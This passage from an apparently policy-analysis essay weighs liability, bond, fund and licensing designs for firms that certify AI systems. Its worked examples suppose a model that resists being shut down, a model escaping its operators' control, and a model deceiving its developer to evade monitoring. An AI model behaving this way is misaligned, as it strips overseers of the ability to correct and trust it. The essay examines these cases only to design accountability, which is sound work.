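A certifier can compensate every victim only if it can pay for all the harm. To be deterred, it needs only enough to lose that the precaution is worth its cost. Under strict liability, the formula gives the amount as

**A > c ÷ ((p₀ − p₁) × q)**

provided that the damages are at least this large. Under an error-free negligence rule, p₀ replaces (p₀ − p₁), because a careful certifier avoids all liability. For the sensor tests, which cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%, the certifier would need more than these amounts:

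| Chance that a liable certifier has to pay | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $200 million |
| 20% | No amount would be enough | $500 million, so only just not enough |

Under a negligence rule, the certifier with $120 million would run the tests if enforcement were certain, even though it could pay for less than a quarter of the harm. If it ran them and the system poisoned the town for some other reason, the residents would get nothing from the certifier. The negligence rule therefore deters a poorly funded certifier best, but it leaves victims of a carefully tested system to seek compensation elsewhere.

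A certifier with $50 million would not run the sensor tests under either strict liability or negligence. It would run them if they cost only $200,000, because they would save it $500,000 even under strict liability. It would also have the full incentive to prevent any accident that cost no more than $50 million. A specialist with METR's net assets would spend at most $54,000 on the tests under strict liability, or $108,000 under negligence.

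Liability for these smaller accidents can also reduce the risk of a catastrophe if the same test detects both dangers. Suppose that checking whether a model resists being shut down costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $40 million accident from 5% to 2%. The $50 million certifier would run the check because it would save an expected $1.2 million (0.03 × $40 million). The same check might also cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would reduce the expected harm to society by another $100 million, even though the catastrophe would hardly have affected the certifier's decision.

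Other dangers have no smaller version. A certifier that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have no minor accidents to fear, only a disaster that would cost far more than it could pay, so liability gives it less reason to run those tests than any others.

The prospect of closing can deter a certifier more than the loss of its current assets alone would. A firm with $50 million in the bank might also expect future profits worth $200 million, and its owners would lose both if a claim destroyed it. With $250 million at stake, the sensor tests would save them $2.5 million on average under strict liability, enough to justify the cost. But the victims could not collect most of the future profits, because those depend on staff and clients who can leave. Andersen's American firm eventually paid Enron's shareholders less than 2% of one year's revenue from before the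 collapse.

The threat of closure is weaker for employees who can find similar work elsewhere, as many of Andersen's did. It also weakens once a firm is in serious trouble. If the $50 million certifier already expects to lose a $60 million lawsuit over one certificate, it has almost nothing left to lose by being careless with the next. A regulator that waited for the lawsuit to end might let the certifier keep issuing certificates when it had the least reason to be careful.

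### Harms after which nobody can sue

Money cannot compensate someone who has died, although a court can make the certifier pay their relatives. A catastrophe that killed whole families would leave some victims with nobody to sue for them. If it destroyed the courts or killed everyone, nobody could collect anything.

In the formula, q would then be zero, so no precaution would have any value to a certifier that cared only about liability. Greater assets would not change this, because after human extinction a certifier worth $10 trillion would pay nothing, the same as one worth $5 million. After a $100 billion accident in a country with working courts, a richer certifier or more insurance would reduce the shortfall in what the certifier could pay. The certifier's staff would still have a reason to prevent extinction, since they would die too, but that reason does not depend on the law.

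Payment would also become less useful in a disaster that left the courts working but ruined much of the economy. Damages can move money from a certifier or insurer to the people who were hurt, but they cannot quickly replace destroyed power stations and farms. The insurer would probably face thousands of other claims from the same event, while the investments it had set aside to pay them lost value.

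In such cases, the law can act against a certifier only before the disaster. At that stage, a careless certificate may have endangered millions of people, but none of them can sue for negligence because it has not yet caused them a loss.

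## What kinds of liability could still discipline an AI certifier?

A certifier that could never pay for a catastrophe may still fear losing a smaller sum or its right to do business, and its staff may fear for their careers. Some liability rules allow lawsuits after an accident but limit what the certifier owes, while others penalise bad work before anyone is hurt.

### Strict liability with a limit

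Under strict liability, the residents would not have to prove what a careful certifier would have tested, but a certifier that had done its job well could be bankrupted. Two American law professors have therefore proposed combining strict liability with a limit.

Partnoy (2001) wanted Congress to change section 11, the US rule on errors in securities filings, so that auditors and other experts could no longer escape liability by proving they had investigated reasonably. Each expert would owe investors a share of whatever its client owed them, and could choose that share subject to a legal minimum. Courts could then decide whether the client was liable without having to examine the expert's work. The drafters of the 1933 Act had also considered strict liability, but dropped it after fierce opposition, mainly from the firms that sell securities.

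*Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) used 5% as an example of a minimum share. At that rate, if the developer in the water case owed its victims $500 million, the certifier would owe $25 million. The law would need to base the share on what the developer owes rather than what it pays. If the developer could pay only $50 million, 5% of its payment would be $2.5 million.

John Coffee preferred a limit based on fees. According to Partnoy, he would make the gatekeeper an insurer of its own verdict, with liability capped at perhaps ten times its highest recent annual revenue from the client. Under a tenfold cap, the water certifier, which charged $4 million, would owe at most $40 million.

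Neither limit would have led the certifier to run the $2 million sensor tests, because they would reduce its expected liability by only $250,000 under the 5% share and $400,000 under the fee-based cap. The tests would be worthwhile for the certifier only if its share exceeded 40% or the cap exceeded fifty times its fee. But either limit would stop the certifier from approving a system that it knew had a 50% chance of poisoning the town. Its expected liability would be $12.5 million under the share or $20 million under the cap, compared with a fee of $4 million.

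The two limits differ most when the harm is unusually large or small. After a $100 billion catastrophe, a 5% share would be $5 billion, which would bankrupt almost any certifier, while the fee-based cap would still be $40 million. Coffee thought his fee-based version was less likely to destroy audit firms and easier to get through Congress. Partnoy objected that a limit based on fees doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. His objection about small frauds applies only if the gatekeeper owes the full multiple of its fees whatever the loss. If the multiple is only a ceiling, the gatekeeper would owe at most $1 million for a $1 million fraud.

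On average, the two proposals might have cost auditors similar amounts. Partnoy cites a study of 1,240 American companies that paid their auditors an average of $1.3 million a year for the audit and $3.2 million for consulting. Ten times the audit fee alone is $13 million, and settlements of investors' class actions averaged between about $15 million and $24 million in 2000–2002, excluding one exceptional case. Under either rule, Enron would have cost Andersen more than three times what its American firm actually paid shareholders. Ten times Andersen's fees is $250 million, or $520 million if consulting counts, and 5% of the $7.2 billion that shareholders recovered is $360 million.

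Partnoy's better argument concerns risky clients. A certifier that suspects a system is dangerous may want to charge more, but under Coffee's rule each extra dollar in fees adds ten dollars to what it could owe. Coffee also has a persuasive reply to the percentage approach. Because there were only four large audit firms, he doubted that any would offer much more than the legal minimum, and managers planning something risky might prefer an auditor with little to lose. If so, the legal minimum would in effect set the percentage, so lawmakers would have to choose it well.

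### Who pays for the risk

Higher liability means higher fees, and Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that higher fees may drive away only the honest clients. Suppose ten developers want certificates. Nine have safe systems, and one has a system with a 10% chance of causing a $500 million accident, but the certifier cannot tell which. Under full strict liability, the certifier expects to pay $50 million in damages, so it raises each developer's fee by $5 million, from $4 million to $9 million. A developer with a safe system that would gain only $7 million from a certificate will no longer buy one. The developer of the dangerous system may stay, because it saved money on safety and has more to gain from looking safe. If the other nine left, the certifier would have to charge the remaining developer $54 million, and the market would probably collapse.

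A limit on liability makes this much less likely. With a 5% share, the certifier expects to pay only $2.5 million, or $250,000 per client, and hardly any clients leave.

As Hamdani also recognises, liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. Suppose a $2 million test would reliably identify the dangerous system. Under full strict liability, the certifier would spend $20 million testing all ten systems, because that would save it $50 million. Fees would rise to $6 million instead of $9 million, and the honest developers would stay. With a 5% share, the certifier would not run the tests, because they would save it only $2.5 million. The limit on liability therefore keeps honest developers in the market partly by removing the certifier's incentive to test.

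Langenbucher argues that strict liability is a worse fit for AI gatekeepers than for financial ones. Laws on AI are new and vague, and researchers still disagree about what terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean. She expects this to make litigation hard to predict and insurance expensive. Certifiers also tend to examine one question, such as bias or robustness, and see only part of the data and the model, so strict liability would fall on a firm poorly placed to prevent the harm.

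Her point about unsettled standards is stronger for some certificates than for others. If a certifier declares a hiring system fair, a court must decide what fairness means before it can tell whether the certificate was wrong. But a court can recognize that a town has been poisoned without a theory of safety. The problem of limited access is harder to answer. Strict liability would give a certifier a reason to refuse to certify a system it had not been allowed to examine properly. Yet a small firm that needs the work may accept whatever access the developer offers, and many useful assessments are deliberately narrow.

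Lawmakers would also have to decide what triggers the liability. Partnoy's proposal covers false or misleading statements. If the water certificate had said only that the system passed its tests under ordinary conditions, it would have been true, and the certifier might have owed nothing. A rule covering any harm from a certified system would make the certifier liable in that case, but it would also make the certifier pay for harm from dangers it had openly declined to examine.

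### Penalties for smaller failures

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil addresses harms too large for anyone to pay for. He proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident that could have been much worse. These damages would reflect what he calls uninsurable risk, the chance of a disaster so severe that no court could enforce an award afterwards. Developers would then pay for that risk before such a disaster happened.

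Suppose a missing safeguard creates a 0.1% chance of an uninsurable disaster that would do $100 billion of harm, and a 5% chance of a minor accident. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. If courts added $2 billion in punitive damages after each such minor accident, the developer would expect to pay 5% of $2 billion, which is also $100 million. Weil would concentrate these damages on cases where preventing the smaller accident would also have made the larger one less likely.

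He designed the proposal for developers, the largest of which could pay a $2 billion award. A certifier with only $50 million would treat that award as a $50 million one, because it could not pay more.

More modest punitive damages could still make such a certifier more careful, because a small accident leaves most of its money untouched. Suppose a check costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 5% to 2%. Under strict liability with only ordinary damages, the check saves the certifier an expected $300,000, so it skips the check. If the court adds $30 million in punitive damages, the expected saving rises to $1.2 million and the check becomes worthwhile.

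American courts would have to change their approach to punitive damages before they could do this. Courts usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages, which would permit the $30 million award but not $2 billion in punitive damages for an accident that caused $40 million in harm. And a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil can fairly answer that a rough estimate is better than imposing no penalty for that risk, as courts do now. For a certifier, a rough estimate may be enough anyway, because the penalty would exceed the certifier's assets across a wide range of probabilities, and it can't pay more than it has.

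A lawsuit also requires someone who was harmed, and the most informative failures may harm nobody. If a model escapes its operators' control for an hour and does no damage, nobody can sue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to report such incidents to the government within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one had happened. They would also have to report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could fine the certifier when a reported incident revealed a fault the certifier should have found, but the bill does not provide for this.

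Fines for near misses may discourage people from reporting them. This is less likely when the developer has to report the incident and the certifier pays the fine, though a developer that wants to keep a friendly certifier might still stay quiet.

### Bonds and clawbacks

A certifier could instead post a bond, which is a sum it deposits with a regulator and forfeits if its work proves inadequate. It could also face a clawback, which would require it to return its fee. Neither penalty has to wait for an accident if the regulator rechecks certificates, as researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat.

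Suppose a regulator rechecks one certificate in five, and a recheck always reveals whether the certifier skipped the sensor tests. Skipping them saves the certifier $2 million but gives it a one-in-five chance of losing its bond, so any bond above $10 million would deter it. Strict liability after an accident would deter it only if it had more than $200 million at stake. The bond can be smaller because 20 certificates in 100 are rechecked, while only one or two are followed by an accident. If each recheck costs as much as the original sensor tests, the regulator would spend an average of $400,000 per certificate to secure tests that save the town an expected $5 million.

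Losing the fee would not be enough by itself. A one-in-five chance of returning $4 million costs the certifier $800,000 on average, so the regulator would have to recheck more than half of all certificates or demand a multiple of the fee. Clawbacks may work better against individuals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC recover bonuses from chief executives and chief financial officers whose companies have to correct their accounts because of misconduct. A certification firm could similarly hold back part of the lead assessor's bonus until the period for rechecks ends.

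Small firms would struggle to post bonds. A specialist with METR's net assets of $5.4 million could not deposit $10 million, and a larger firm with twenty clients might have to deposit $200 million. The regulator could accept one bond for all of a firm's certificates and require the firm to replace it after a forfeit. A surety company could also guarantee the bond for a fee. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety can demand its money back from the certifier, so the certifier would still risk its own money, and the surety would want to know whether the certifier could repay it.

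How well a bond works depends on the rule for forfeiting it. A regulator can easily establish that a certifier invented a result or skipped a test it had promised. Deciding whether the certifier should have thought of a test that nobody had suggested is much harder, and the certifier would fight a $10 million forfeit on those grounds as hard as it would fight a lawsuit.

### A fund that the whole industry pays into

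The American nuclear industry has a system for paying claims that no single company could afford. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers would not fully cover the risk of a reactor accident. Under figures the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 2023, the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors and a small surcharge for legal costs, this makes about $16 billion available. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what further help to give. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, far too little to require contributions from other operators.

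Twenty AI certifiers that each promised up to $25 million, in five annual instalments, could together cover the $500 million award in the water case but only 0.5% of a $100 billion catastrophe. Some might fail before they finished paying.

The fund would compensate the residents much better than it would deter the certifier. A careless member pays the same $25 million as a careful one, so running the sensor tests saves a member only $250,000, as it would under Partnoy's 5% share. But the tests save the twenty members $5 million in total, so the members have good reason to make such tests a condition of membership and to inspect one another's work. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants, although fear of stricter regulation probably mattered as much as the contributions they might owe. But certifiers who inspect their rivals could set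 rules that keep out newcomers, or treat each other leniently, expecting the same in return.

Copying the nuclear system exactly would remove the certifier's liability. Under that system, the operators' insurance and contributions cover anyone legally liable for an accident, including suppliers, so an engineer who carelessly approved a reactor part would not have to pay the victims. The AI equivalent would be a fund financed by developers, which have far more money than their certifiers. The fund could compensate victims on a useful scale, but certifiers would have little to fear unless it could reclaim some of the money from careless ones.

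### The person who signs

A penalty on an individual can work even when the firm has no money. Suppose the lead assessor in the water case would lose a $200,000 bonus by insisting on the sensor tests and upsetting the client, while a ban from the profession would cost the assessor $3 million in future earnings. If the regulator rechecks one certificate in five, the expected loss from skipping the tests is $600,000, so the assessor insists on them. The threat to the assessor does not have to match the $2 million cost of the tests, because the firm would pay for them.

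The House of Representatives' bill would make a named person responsible for each report from an IVO, a licensed body that assesses the largest developers. The lead partner would have to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment had followed the rules. Once the developer had said how it would fix any problems, the partner would have a week to sign an opinion on whether those steps were enough.

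The bill's section on IVOs sets fines for developers but none for the partner who signs. Existing law may fill part of that gap. The IVO has to send its report to the Commerce Department, and deliberately lying to the federal government about something material is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The bill's immunity mentions only the IVO, not its partners or employees. If a court read this literally, victims who could not sue the firm might be able to sue the partner for carelessness. That would be a poor outcome, since the partner could pay them very little and sensible people might refuse to sign.

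Penalties for knowingly false certificates are fairer but hard to enforce. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with up to twenty years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial under that rule. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud there, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy, who said they had deceived him.

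Such a rule can also encourage partners not to ask questions. One answer is to make them certify what their team did as well as what they believe. A partner who signs a statement that the system was tested with a failed sensor has to check whether it was, because signing without checking could be fraud under *Ultramares*. Someone other than the certifier would have to write the list of tests, though, or the certifier might leave out an awkward one.

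### Losing the licence

A certifier that loses its licence also loses its future profits, which were worth $200 million in the earlier example. Since the sensor tests cost $2 million, a chance of just over 1% that the regulator would discover it had skipped them and revoke its licence is enough to make the certifier run them. This penalty doesn't require a victim to come forward or a court to value the harm. However, the certifier in the water case as described needed no licence, so a regulator could not have used this penalty against it.

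The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would use this threat against IVOs even though it protects them from most lawsuits. It tells the Commerce Department to write rules that require revoking an IVO's licence in any of six situations. These include departing from its approved methods in a way that seriously impairs its work, losing its independence from the AI industry, and using methods that new technology has made obsolete. An IVO must also lose its licence if the risk of catastrophe from models it has verified does not stay acceptable, which in the bill means lower than a model's expected benefits.

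This last rule is a kind of strict liability, with loss of the licence as the penalty. It applies even if the IVO was careful and nobody was hurt. The IVO can keep its licence only if it identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer's refusal to carry out that remedy was to blame rather than any weakness in the IVO's own work.

The bill would let the Commerce Department order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. In the earlier example of a frontier model that runs a waterworks and resists being shut down, a second assessor might discover this behaviour before the model poisoned anyone. If the danger outweighed the model's benefits, the first IVO would then lose its licence for having missed it. The immunity would not protect the licence, because it covers claims for losses. An IVO that had reported the behaviour and proposed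 a fix that would have worked could keep operating, even if the developer ignored the fix.

The rule gives an IVO good reason to look for faults and write them down. A vague list of worries would not protect it, because it has to recommend an adequate remedy. But the safest recommendation for the IVO is always the most drastic one, such as not releasing the model. A careful IVO could also lose its licence over a fault that no known test would have found, so it might avoid the newest and least understood models, which most need an outside assessment.

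The exception can also penalise an IVO for reporting its own mistake. The bill requires an IVO to send the government a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If the finding was wrong because the IVO's methods were deficient, that report may provide the evidence for revoking its licence, so the IVO might be tempted to delay the decision. A rule that spared firms which promptly corrected honest mistakes would produce better information, but it would also let some careless firms go unpunished.

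A regulator will also find it hard to close one of only a few IVOs. Prosecutors faced the same difficulty with KPMG after Andersen's collapse. If there were only two IVOs, revoking one licence would leave the other to assess every large developer. The bill requires the department to revoke the licence once it makes the necessary finding, but officials who fear the consequences could avoid making that finding. A temporary ban on new clients, like the one Germany's regulator imposed on EY after Wirecard, is a more credible threat because it is less disruptive.

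A regulator could also leave some of the punishment to customers. In *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, Coffee (2019) proposed that audit regulators publish comparable grades for auditors on a mandatory curve, and that a minority of shareholders, perhaps 10%, be able to put a replacement auditor to a vote. He thought this more feasible than relying on lawsuits in places where the law discourages investors from suing together. For AI certifiers, the regulator could publish how often rechecks confirmed each firm's results, and waterworks could refuse certificates from firms with poor grades. However, a curve only ranks certifiers against each other, so one of them would still come top even if they all skipped the sensor tests.

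The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Does the certifier need deep pockets? | When does the penalty fall? | Risk of over-cautious refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a share of the damages | Yes, because the share grows with the harm | After an accident | High if the share is large |
| Strict liability up to a multiple of the fee | No, if the firm can afford the multiple | After an accident | Moderate, because the firm knows the most it can lose |
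| Punitive damages for smaller accidents | To some extent, because its assets limit the penalty | Before a catastrophe, if a smaller accident comes first | High |
| Bond or clawback, with rechecks | Some, for the bond | Before | Low if forfeits depend on skipped or invented tests |
| Pooled fund | Not individually, but the members together do | After, although membership rules apply before | Moderate |
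| Personal duties on the person who signs | No | Before, if someone checks | Low for lies, high for honest mistakes |
| Licence revocation | No, but it needs future business to lose | Before | High under the FRONTIER Act's rule |

Most of these designs risk encouraging over-caution because they penalise only wrongful approvals. A developer whose safe system was refused can rarely prove that it was safe, and nobody else notices the mistake. Rechecks could correct some of this if the regulator also sent a sample of refusals to a second laboratory and cut the fees of certifiers that had reported nonexistent faults. This would work when the second laboratory can test the reported fault, such as a sensor failure that causes an overdose, but not when the refusal was based on a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, because a system that dangerous would still pass almost every recheck.
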